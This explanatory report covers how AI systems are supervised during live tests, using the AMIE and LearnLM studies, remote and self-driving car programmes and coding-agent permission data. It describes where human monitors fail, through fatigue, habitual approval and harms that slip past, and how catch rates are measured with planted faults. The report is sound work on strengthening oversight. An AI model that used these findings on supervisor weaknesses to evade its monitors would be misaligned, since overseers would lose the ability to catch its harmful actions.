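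How easily someone can check the warning also matters. If a system flags bleeding on a brain scan, a radiologist can look at the scan again, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. A forecast that a patient will deteriorate within four days is much harder to confirm, and acting on it may mean giving treatment the patient doesn't need.

The simplest policy is for nobody to look at the outputs until the outcomes are known. No researcher then knowingly stays silent about a patient in danger, and the outputs are less likely to leak. But this protects researchers more than patients, because leaving the outputs unread doesn't make a patient any less ill.

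For systems that flag immediate and checkable dangers, a better policy is to have a clinician outside the treating team review the most serious flags and contact the ward only if the patient's own records confirm the danger. The trial is no longer silent for patients whose wards are contacted, so the evaluators have to report them separately. This makes the results slightly less precise, but those patients' doctors learn of the danger. Suppose the system flags 100 patients and the clinician contacts the ward about five. If 38 of the other 95 deteriorate, the share of correct alarms lies between 38% and 43%, depending on what would have happened to the five without the warning.

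When nobody can check a forecast on the spot, an independent group can review the results partway through the trial and end the silent phase early if the warnings prove reliable. Doctors can then start to see the warnings and decide for themselves, so the system still doesn't act alone. The evaluators and the ethics committee should agree on these rules before the trial starts, so that a researcher who notices an alarming score doesn't have to invent them.

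## Setting up a live test under human supervision

From the first day of a live test, the triage assistant's ratings determine who sees a doctor next, so a wrong rating can hurt someone. The patients' main protection is a nurse who can overrule the assistant. Her catch rate, the share of harmful ratings she stops in time, depends on how the hospital sets up her job as well as on her skill.

The hospital can have the supervisor approve each patient's rating before it takes effect, or let every rating take effect immediately and have her watch for bad ones. The choice matters most when she is distracted, because requiring her approval then leaves a patient without a rating until she returns, while only having her watch lets a harmful rating stand.

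Approval is slower, and someone who approves 300 ratings in a shift may stop reading them. For some systems approval is impossible, since no driver could approve every movement of a steering wheel. A hospital can also mix the two. It might let the assistant move patients up the queue immediately but require approval before it sends anyone with chest pain to the waiting room.

### Consent and reversal

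Before the test starts, the hospital has to decide who may be exposed to the assistant's mistakes. In the European Union, Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act set conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so these articles probably cover the assistant. Under the Act's timetable, they apply from 2 August 2026.

The developer must send a test plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer. A test may last six months and can be extended by up to six more.

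Participants must normally give informed consent in advance. The developer has to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask someone to reverse or disregard the system's output. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions effectively.

Consent works well when each person deals with the system separately, as in a chat. In triage, a patient who refuses still waits in a queue that the assistant has arranged for everyone else. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, and it isn't obvious whether this patient does. Consent is even harder to get in road tests, because nobody can ask every pedestrian. People who can't consent depend on the supervisor and on the limits the tester puts on the system.

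A nurse can correct a rating in a second, but that doesn't undo the two hours a patient has already spent in the waiting room. The hospital could therefore limit how long a rating stands unchecked, for instance by having a nurse look at every patient within 20 minutes of a minor rating. It could also start with the actions that do the least harm when they are wrong. Moving a patient forward makes the others wait a little longer, so the assistant might at first be allowed to do only that.

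### A physician watching every chat

Google made these choices cautiously when it tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 people completed a chat with AMIE between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. The doctor still examined the patient and chose the treatment. The main danger was probably that a falsely reassured patient might ignore a serious symptom in the days before the appointment.

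The study admitted only adults who already belonged to the practice, had English as their main language and had booked the appointment for a single complaint. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded women known to be pregnant, because of the ethics board's restrictions, and people with mental health complaints, because earlier studies hadn't validated AMIE for them. It later dropped two people who had booked for one problem but wanted to discuss another, which related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other.

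One of seven physicians watched each patient's chat with AMIE live, through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician's camera and microphone were off. Patients therefore needed a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who only had a phone and probably made the group younger.

The physician had to interrupt the chat in any of four situations:

- someone was at immediate risk of harm;
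- the patient showed significant distress related to the AI;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

The potential for clinical harm is by far the broadest of these criteria. It lets a physician stop a danger that nobody foresaw, but two physicians might apply it differently, which makes the number of stops harder to interpret.

After each chat, the physician debriefed the patient to answer questions and correct any errors. The team ran a pilot with ten patients, then paused recruiting while staff read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked. They found no reason to change the protocol.

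Nobody stopped a chat, though 100 chats are too few to rule out a rare but dangerous failure. On three occasions, however, the supervising physician said something to the patient during or after the chat:

- One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care.
- A third corrected AMIE's claim that an operation was still to come, when the patient had already had it.

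The operation date is the only clear error. The two remarks about emergencies matter more for unsupervised use, because in both cases a physician thought the chat had left an important question open. If only stops are counted, all three chats are scored as complete successes.

The count also doesn't cover chats that broke down. Of the 114 patients who began, seven dropped out because of technical trouble or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed.

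For the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, three physicians used the medical records to determine the final diagnosis eight weeks later. AMIE's list of up to seven suggestions had included it, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the top three in 73 (75%) and first in 55 (56%).

These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the doctor who made it often had access to AMIE's suggestions. If the suggestions influenced the doctor, AMIE was scored partly against its own output. Its accuracy was slightly lower in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis, but the difference could be due to chance.

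In effect, the study also included a silent trial, in which AMIE wrote plans for further tests, treatment and follow-up that neither the patients nor their doctors saw. Physicians compared these plans with the doctors' own without knowing who had written each. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of a physical examination, the patient's records and AMIE's transcript.

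Halfway through the study, AMIE became slow, so the team replaced its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The absence of stops therefore covers two systems, with about 50 chats each. This matters little in a feasibility study, but it would be a serious weakness if someone cited all 100 chats in support of running one version alone.

### What patient actors could not have shown

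AMIE had already done well in consultations with actors. Actors present the complaint in their script, so those consultations wouldn't have revealed that people book for one problem and raise another. Actors also don't have to share private information of their own. Fewer than half of the real patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, and real patients tended to rate its conversation lower than actors had in earlier studies.

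Actors also don't go on to a real appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. In 57% of the other 44, the doctor said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. Two patients missed their appointments, one because the symptoms had gone away, and neither came to harm.

Even with real patients, the study had limits. The patients knew that a physician was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Nobody was sent to emergency care during the study, so it couldn't test whether AMIE would send patients there when necessary. Google funded the study and employed many of its authors, so an independent replication would be valuable.

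### Tutors approving every message

In a trial in five UK secondary schools, teachers instead approved the system's messages before they were sent. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online mathematics platform Eedi, describes how 17 experienced teachers supervised LearnLM, a language model tuned for teaching, for seven weeks in May and June 2025. When a pupil aged 13 to 15 got a question wrong, LearnLM drafted the tutoring messages in a chat, and the supervising teacher could send each draft, edit it or replace it.

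The tutors had to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. This standard is much stricter than AMIE's stop criteria, because a tutor could reject a message that was merely clumsy. It also gave the researchers far more to study, with 926 corrections rather than a count of zero.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. In another 2%, they altered only one or two characters, usually to change or remove an emoji. The median correction changed 59 characters. Tutors adjusted the pace in 44.3% of corrections, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, and the tone in 19.5%. Because most corrections had nothing to do with accuracy, treating the 25.6% edit rate as an error rate would be badly misleading.

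The tutors later reviewed only the drafts that someone had edited or rewritten, and found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. Five is a minimum, because this review would have missed any false statement that a tutor sent without noticing it. A fairer estimate would need a second group of teachers to check a random sample of the 2,691 drafts that the tutors approved.

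Pupils learned at least as well with LearnLM and a supervisor as with a human tutor alone. On their second attempt at the question, 93.0% answered correctly after a LearnLM session and 91.2% after a session with a human tutor. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2% and 60.7%, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM.

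These results are for tutors and the model working together. They can't show how pupils would have done with the unedited drafts, because each edit a tutor made affected the rest of the chat.

The two studies also placed different demands on their supervisors. A physician supervised each AMIE chat from start to finish. In the schools, 82.4% of the tutors said that LearnLM's most useful feature was helping them support several pupils at once. Supporting more pupils is a large part of LearnLM's appeal, but each extra chat leaves tutors less time to read each draft. The trial couldn't measure how much faster the tutors worked, because they switched between supervising LearnLM and teaching pupils themselves within the same lesson.

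The pupils consented to the trial and knew that their tutors might use AI. The chat window looked the same in both kinds of session, so pupils couldn't tell from it which kind they were in. This made the comparison fairer but meant giving each pupil less information.

### Time to step in

A supervisor needs a clear rule for when to step in. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes one from Vay, a company whose drivers control cars from a desk over a wireless link. The safety driver in the car supervises a human trainee, but the job is much the same as supervising software. The trainee announces each intended manoeuvre. The safety driver takes over, by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel, if the trainee departs from the announcement, breaks a traffic rule or creates a potential danger.

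The announcements are a good idea for automated systems too. A supervisor who knows that a car is about to turn left can object before it turns, instead of taking time to infer the plan from the car's movements.

Over about 14,300 km in Las Vegas, Vay's safety drivers took control 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or about once every 78 km. The companion paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), also counts harsh manoeuvres, such as braking harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. Counting these can give an early warning of trouble and doesn't depend on the safety driver's judgement.

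Even a good rule fails if there isn't time to follow it. The supervisor can prevent harm only if:

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

The last term is the time between the first visible sign of a mistake and the moment when it is too late to prevent harm. It may be a second or two in a car but hours in a chat like AMIE's, where a physician who misses an error can therefore often still correct it in the debrief.

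Suppose a test car travels at 35 miles per hour, the highest limit on the roads Vay used, towards a parked lorry. To stop gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start braking about 41 metres away. If it fails to brake then and the supervisor notices immediately but takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 23 metres, leaving about 17. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 15 metres, so she stops with two metres to spare, but she would hit the lorry if she reacted a fifth of a second later.

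A safety driver can't safely wait to find out whether the car will brake late. She has to step in while it might still do the right thing, so some of her interventions will be unnecessary. Testers should accept this and tell supervisors that they do, because a driver who has to justify every needless intervention to a manager will soon start to wait longer.

Some actions happen too fast for the supervisor to intervene, and they may injure the supervisor. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, companies reported at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025. The figure comes from US workplace safety data that TechCrunch obtained. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, which relies on the same report, mentions sprains, back pain and whiplash.

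A fast-moving steering wheel caught one test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Drivers keep their hands near the wheel so they can take over, which makes this injury hard to avoid. Another driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. Stopping may have been the right decision, so that case doesn't show that the software was wrong.

A live test can harm its supervisors, and the tester has to record that harm separately from interventions. Current Zoox drivers said that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. The rate of injuries from hard braking can't be calculated without the distance driven. But a record of interventions would probably omit most of these injuries, because by the time a driver feels the brakes, it is too late to override them.

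### Attention, trust and habit

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. The driver had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip and looked up about a second before the crash.

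The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change erased the history of her movements, so the software kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The driver got no warning until that second had passed, when an alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

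Uber had thus designed the software to rely on the driver in emergencies, while giving her a job that made it difficult to stay alert. It had put two people in each car until late 2017, when it removed one. Cameras recorded the remaining driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

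People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments for the British air force in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer like a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Trust makes the problem worse, because each uneventful hour gives a supervisor good reason to believe that the next one will be uneventful too.

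A better system doesn't always make a supervised test safer. Suppose an early version makes ten dangerous mistakes in 1,000 hours and the supervisor catches 95% of them, so on average half a mistake gets through. An improved version makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 hours, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches only 50%. Half a mistake still gets through on average, so the people around the system are no safer.

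Prior approval spares supervisors the long stretches with nothing to do, but it encourages them to approve by habit. Coding agents often ask their users for permission before running a command. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's agent approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, or users may have stopped reading them.

The approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that five of 1,000 requests are harmful and the user rejects 70. A careful user's 70 might include all five. If a careless user rejects 70 at random, there is about a 70% chance that they include none of the five. Both users have an approval rate of 93%.

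Many users eventually stop approving requests one by one. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening.

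This may be sensible, since a person who reads five important steps closely could catch more problems than someone who clicks through 100 trivial ones. But the figures don't show whether it works, because people interrupt an agent when they change their minds or want to add a detail, as well as to prevent harm. The figures also come from the agent's developer and describe ordinary use, in which nobody recorded which actions were dangerous.

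### Measuring and raising the catch rate

To measure a catch rate, the tester has to know which harmful actions the supervisor missed. Live records can't provide a full list, so testers usually plant faults. On a closed track, engineers can make a car drift out of its lane or ignore a dummy pedestrian, and count how often the safety driver corrects it in time. If she corrects 34 of 40 planted faults in time, her measured catch rate is 85%, though a firm estimate would need many more faults.

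With prior approval, the tester can plant faults during the live test. A platform like the one in the UK schools could occasionally show a tutor a draft with a wrong answer and block it if the tutor tried to send it, so the pupil would never see the mistake. No comparable safeguard exists for a car on a public road, where a planted fault could cause a crash.

The planted faults have to resemble the system's real mistakes. Suppose a triage nurse catches 95% of obvious errors, such as a minor rating for crushing chest pain, but only 40% of subtle ones, such as a missed early infection. If half the planted faults are obvious and half are subtle, the measured catch rate is 67.5%. If nine in ten of the assistant's real errors are subtle, the true rate is 45.5%.

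Planted faults also have to be rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools among images of other objects missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A safety driver who spends 20 minutes in a simulator, knowing that something will go wrong, will therefore do better than she would after three dull hours on the road. A realistic test puts a few faults at unpredictable moments late in a normal shift. Each fault then takes a lot of testing time, and testers will be tempted to use more faults in less time.

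The tester should time each step as well as the whole response. If supervisors notice faults quickly but hesitate, clearer rules and more practice may help. If they notice late, the cause may be fatigue or a poor display. If they react promptly and still fail, the only remedy is to give them more time, for instance by slowing the car or holding each triage rating for two minutes before it affects the queue.

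Shorter shifts and regular breaks are the obvious response to Mackworth's results. A second observer can also help. If each of two people misses 20% of faults and their lapses are unrelated, only 4% of faults will get past both. In practice their lapses are related, because both get tired at the same hour and each may rely on the other. Giving them different jobs, such as having one watch the road while the other watches what the software has detected, reduces this problem.

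Cameras that track a driver's eyes can sound an alarm when she looks down for too long. After the Tempe crash, Uber added this kind of monitoring and went back to two people in each car. An alarm that sounds while the driver is looking at her phone could save a life, unlike a recording that nobody watches. But cameras detect only where a driver is looking, and she can stare at the road while thinking about something else. Planted faults are a better check on whether she is paying attention, so the tester needs both cameras and planted faults.

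### Records and stopping rules

The test is worth little as evidence unless the tester records what the system was about to do before the supervisor changed it. For each action, the log should include:

- the inputs, the software version and the action that the system proposed;
- what the supervisor could see at that moment;
- what the supervisor did, when and why;
- what happened afterwards, including corrections in a debrief and harm to the supervisor.

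The UK trial stored each draft, the tutor's decision and the message the pupil received. From these records, the researchers learned that most edits weren't about accuracy. At Vay, researchers later classified the reason for each intervention from video. This takes longer than asking the safety driver, but it lets someone else check her account. Having both the video and her account is best, since the video may not show what made her nervous.

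The tester also needs rules for stopping the whole test, not just a single action. The AI Act requires a developer to respond to a serious incident by reducing the danger immediately or, failing that, suspending or ending the test. A hospital should also set lower thresholds for pausing. It might pause if a nurse misses a dangerous rating, even if the patient is unharmed, or if the share of planted faults she catches falls below an agreed level. It should also pause when too few trained nurses are on duty, because if the supervisor is overstretched, the system can end up running unsupervised without anyone having decided that it should.

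The team should also decide in advance when the test will end if nothing goes wrong. Brodeur and colleagues planned to recruit until 200 patients had consented or 100 had completed a chat, whichever came first. A team that can stop whenever it likes may stop after a lucky week, which will make the system look better than it is. If the test is paused, someone outside the development team should decide whether to resume it. If the developers change the software during the pause, they should report the cases from before and after the change separately.

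## Working out what would have happened without the supervisor

When a safety driver brakes just before her car reaches a cyclist, the log shows what the car was doing and how she responded, but it doesn't show whether the car would have braked on its own half a second later. Her braking prevented the outcome the evaluator most needs to know about, so the record of a supervised test describes the system and the supervisor together.

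### What a supervised record measures

Suppose a harmful action means one that would hurt someone if nobody stopped it. The harm in a live supervised test then has two sources:

$$\text{observed harm rate}=\text{rate of harmful system actions}\times(1-\text{catch rate})+\text{rate of harm caused by interventions}$$

If we leave out the last term for now, a fleet of supervised cars that causes one harm per million miles could be taking 10 harmful actions per million miles with supervisors who catch 90% of them, 20 with supervisors who catch 95%, or 50 with supervisors who catch 98%. Without supervisors, the fleet would do five times as much harm in the last case as in the first, although its supervised record is the same in both.

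An evaluator can work backwards from the supervisor's catch rate to the rate of harmful actions, but needs to know the catch rate precisely. The safety driver who corrected 34 of 40 planted faults, for example, could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 94%. One harm per million supervised miles would then mean that the system took between about 3 and 18 harmful actions over that distance. Small errors in the catch rate matter more when the supervisor catches nearly everything. The same harm rate would mean 50 harmful actions per million miles if the catch rate were 98%, and 100 if it were 99%.

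The last term matters because a safety driver who brakes for no good reason may cause a rear-end collision that wouldn't have happened without her. If interventions caused 0.3 of the one harm per million miles, only 0.7 would come from the system's own actions, and a catch rate of 90% would imply 7 harmful actions per million miles instead of 10.

The evaluator can avoid estimating the catch rate by examining the interventions. The number of harmful actions the system took is the number of harms it caused plus the number of interventions that prevented one, though it is hard to determine which interventions did. For example, if a system causes one harm in a million miles and the supervisor intervenes 200 times, preventing 19 others, the system took 20 harmful actions.

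### Continuing the drive in simulation

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed takeovers by the safety drivers in its cars around Phoenix, Arizona. After each takeover, the company simulated the next few seconds as if the driver had done nothing.

1. The simulation starts from the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The self-driving software receives the recorded sensor data and drives on.
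2. The simulator checks whether the car would have overlapped at any moment with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it would have, the simulator replaces that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted, then checks again.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates how serious the injuries would be from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because other people's recorded movements were partly a response to what the safety driver did. In the paper's example, a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no need to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the car behind follows its recorded path and hits it from behind. A real driver would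 probably have braked, so Waymo's model has the driver behind brake or swerve after a reaction time.

The assumed reaction time can determine whether a model produces a collision. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and brake equally hard to a stop. The driver behind avoids a collision if she starts braking within 1.33 seconds of the car in front. A model that assumes she takes 1.2 seconds therefore produces no collision, but one that assumes 1.5 seconds does.

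Waymo ran the software version that was in the car at the time. The company had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so those versions would probably have done better on these events than on new ones. The drawback is that the results describe software that Waymo has since replaced.

### What the simulated contacts added

The data cover 6.1 million miles with a safety driver, all in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars were in 20 real contacts of any kind, including one with a pedestrian or cyclist who bumped into a stationary car. Another 27 contacts happened only in simulation. Two of the real contacts would have been worse without the takeover, so the paper classifies them by their simulated outcomes. This gives 18 real outcomes and 29 simulated ones.

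| Type of contact | Real outcome | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |
| Serious enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 |

Waymo's safety drivers changed the kind of harm in the record as well as the amount. A safety driver can do little to stop other drivers hitting the car from behind, but Waymo's were good at avoiding vehicles that pulled out or turned across their path. Rear-end collisions therefore look like the main problem in the real outcomes. Without the safety drivers, collisions with such crossing vehicles would have been almost as common, and these make up five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag.

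One of the real contacts happened in a driverless car, which leaves 19 in the supervised miles, or 3.1 per million miles. With the 27 contacts that happened only in simulation, the rate would have been 7.5 per million. If the simulations are right, the safety drivers prevented 27 of 46 contacts, a catch rate of 59%, though many of the others were gentle bumps from behind.

Schwall and colleagues stress that nearly all the contacts, including the eight most serious, involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. This is relevant to blame, but it doesn't show that the collisions were unavoidable, since the safety drivers avoided most of those in the simulated column. Schwall and colleagues also warn against treating these drivers as typical. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and gave them nothing to do but watch the road and the car, so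 an ordinary driver might have hit some of the vehicles they avoided.

The driverless miles are the only direct check on the simulated rate, but there are too few of them to test it well. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, 65,000 miles would produce about half a contact on average. One contact occurred, when another car hit the Waymo from behind, and Waymo chose the end date of the period to include it.

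### How far to trust the simulations

The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. It showed a contact in 27 or more, so the cars must have left automated mode more than 27,000 times. The conclusion depends heavily on the simulator being right about the cases without contact. If one in 1,000 of them would really have ended in a contact, the count is missing about 27 contacts, as many as the simulation found.

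Mistakes of this kind are likely because the model gives each road user a single response. A takeover in which one driver in ten would have reacted too late counts as no contact. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a distracted driver could have turned some safe results into collisions, and that some simulated collisions might not have happened. They suggest giving each case a probability of contact instead. Ten takeovers, each with a 10% chance of contact, would then add one expected contact to the total, whereas a single-response model may add none.

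Some cases also depend on a judgement about how a particular person would have reacted. In the head-on case, a car was driving the wrong way in the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo had assumed that the other driver was too drunk, ill or tired to react, which seems reasonable for someone driving on the wrong side of the road. If the simulation had made that driver swerve, the collision would not have appeared in the table.

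The recorded sensor data show the road from the path the real car took after the takeover. The further the simulated car moves from that path, the less the recording matches what its sensors would have detected, which is one reason to simulate only a few seconds. The method also leaves out any collisions after the first, although in crash records from similar roads the later ones are seldom worse.

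Waymo owns the models of human reactions, so outsiders can read its descriptions of the contacts but can't rerun the simulations with different assumptions. The company based the models on published research and fitted them to data on real collisions and near-collisions, but it has a strong commercial interest in a low number of contacts. An independent evaluator could at least ask for the results with slower and faster reaction times, to see how much that number changes.

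Evaluators can also test the simulator on moments when the safety driver left the car alone. They start the simulation there, as if the driver had taken over, and compare the result with the recording of what the car and the people around it did. Near misses are the best moments to use, because other people had to react and the recording shows how. If the simulator gets many of these moments wrong, its results after real takeovers deserve little trust. A good score is less conclusive, because safety drivers tend to leave the car alone in easier situations.

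Even perfect simulations would apply only to the conditions of the test. The test roads had speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, and the cars didn't drive in heavy rain or dust storms. The results can't support a claim about freeways. Kelety reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that the state has since barred Waymo's cars from them after recent incidents.

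### Why disengagement counts mislead

Counting disengagements is much easier than simulating them, and a low count looks like a sign of a good system. But the count includes interventions that prevented nothing and leaves out harmful actions that the supervisor missed. Two invented companies show how badly this can mislead:

| Per million miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions by the system | 10 | 50 |
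| Harmful actions that drivers stopped | 10 | 40 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 490 | 60 |
| Disengagements reported | 500 | 100 |
| Harms that got through | 0 | 10 |

Company B reports a fifth as many disengagements, although its system is five times as dangerous and its drivers fail to prevent ten harms. Ranking companies by disengagements would reward those that tell their safety drivers to wait before taking over.

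Companies also count different things. In their count for Vay, Hans and Adamy left out takeovers caused by technical failures or by other people's bad driving. Waymo counted every exit from automated mode in its 2020 paper. California's old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered an exit only if the technology had failed or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's 2026 rules, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If the regulator read the rule more broadly than its wording, companies may well have disagreed about what to report.

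The reports companies filed in California were often uninformative. In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) analysed those from 2014 to 2020 and found that test drivers had started more than 80% of the disengagements. The totals therefore depended largely on when drivers chose to step in. One typical explanation was "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", and readers can't tell from this what the car was about to do. The researchers excluded Apple's and Uber's records because these repeated the same information hundreds of thousands of times.

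Comparing one company with its own past avoids only some of these problems. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, examined Waymo's disengagements in San Francisco for cars that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. Disengagements attributed to software became much less frequent after about six months. Those attributed to perception, such as a camera failing to detect an object accurately, became more frequent per mile as the cars' mileage rose. The perception software may have got worse, the cars may have moved to harder streets, or the drivers may have become more cautious.

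The reports don't say which software version each car was running, so Jäger and colleagues had to assume that a group of cars ran the same version. The standard model of how reliability improves during testing fitted the software disengagements so poorly that Jäger and colleagues couldn't use it for forecasts. A falling number of disengagements is also hard to interpret, because supervisors who have come to trust a system may intervene later.

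### California's new reports

California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. The department said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had asked for a narrower measure so that they wouldn't have to report routine takeovers.

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires companies that test with a safety driver to send monthly reports of their collisions, braking events, miles driven and system failures, starting on 26 August 2026. They must also report each collision separately within five days. Companies running driverless tests report immobilised cars instead of system failures, since there is no driver to take over. Companies in commercial service report most of their figures quarterly.

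California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is degraded. The company must report a failure when the test driver takes over in response to it. When the company applies to test without a driver, it must give the number of failures in the past year and describe what caused each one, along with its collisions and braking events.

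The new measure removes much of the noise, and reporting miles every month makes it possible to calculate rates. But the measure may exclude some of the most important interventions. Suppose every part of a car works as designed, the software wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, and the safety driver brakes in time. The old rule clearly covered this takeover, because safety required it. Under the new one, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned and that the driver was being careful. The definition is broad enough for the department to disagree, so whether such cases are reported will depend largely on how the department applies it. Reports of braking events may include some of these cases, but not those in which the driver steered away instead.

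The reports also don't show what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* covers the date, time and place of each failure and its causes, which the company picks from nine codes such as software, weather and the actions of other road users. None of the codes is for the outcome without the driver. A regulator could ask companies to simulate each case without the takeover and report the outcome and their assumptions.

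### Rejected medical advice

An evaluator can copy part of Waymo's method in a hospital. Suppose the triage assistant rates a woman's chest pain as minor, and the nurse overrules it and sends her straight to a doctor. The evaluator can use the hospital's records of when every other patient arrived and how long their treatment took to simulate the afternoon's queue with her in the place the assistant gave her. The simulation might show that she would have waited 110 minutes.

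Working out what would have happened to her during those 110 minutes is much harder. A car's path over the next three seconds follows from its speed, its brakes and a few people's reactions, but no simulator can predict one patient's illness as accurately. The assistant might also have corrected itself by raising her rating if a nurse had measured her blood pressure again after an hour in the waiting room and found a worrying result. Nobody took that measurement, because by then she was with a doctor.

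Her diagnosis can help, because it usually doesn't depend on where she waited. A wait of 110 minutes would have been dangerous if the doctor found a heart attack, but harmless if he found a pulled muscle. For diagnoses between these two, the hospital needs a panel of doctors to judge how much harm the delay would have done.

Doctors who know the nurse intervened may assume she had a good reason. The hospital can reduce this bias by mixing overruled ratings with ones the nurse let stand, without telling the doctors which are which. It knows how patients fared when the nurse let the rating stand, so it can also measure how often the panel is right about those cases. This is the medical version of pretending that a takeover happened, and it has the same weakness, since those cases are probably easier than the ones where the nurse intervened.

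Some cases will remain undecided, and the evaluator should report a range instead of guessing. Suppose nurses overrule 200 of 10,000 ratings and miss five harmful ones. The panel decides that 150 of the overruled ratings would have been harmless and 20 harmful, and can't agree on the other 30. The assistant then gave between 25 and 55 harmful ratings per 10,000. If the agreed limit is 60, the hospital doesn't need to settle the undecided cases, but if it is 40, the hospital can't tell from the supervised test whether the assistant meets it.

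The range is wider for advice whose effects take months to appear, such as advice to switch heart medicines. By then the patient may have changed her diet, skipped doses or seen another doctor, and each of these could depend on the advice she received. For minor disagreements, the hospital could compare the results directly by choosing at random whether to follow the doctor's suggestion or the system's, if the doctor considers both acceptable and the patient agrees. The hospital can't do this for dangerous suggestions, which matter most when deciding whether to remove the doctor.

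### Blocked software actions

Evaluators can test the first effect more exactly in software. If a supervisor stops a coding agent from deleting a folder, the evaluator can restore an isolated copy of the computer as it was at that moment, let the deletion go ahead and list the lost files. The evaluator doesn't have to model a driver's reactions, and the original files stay safe.

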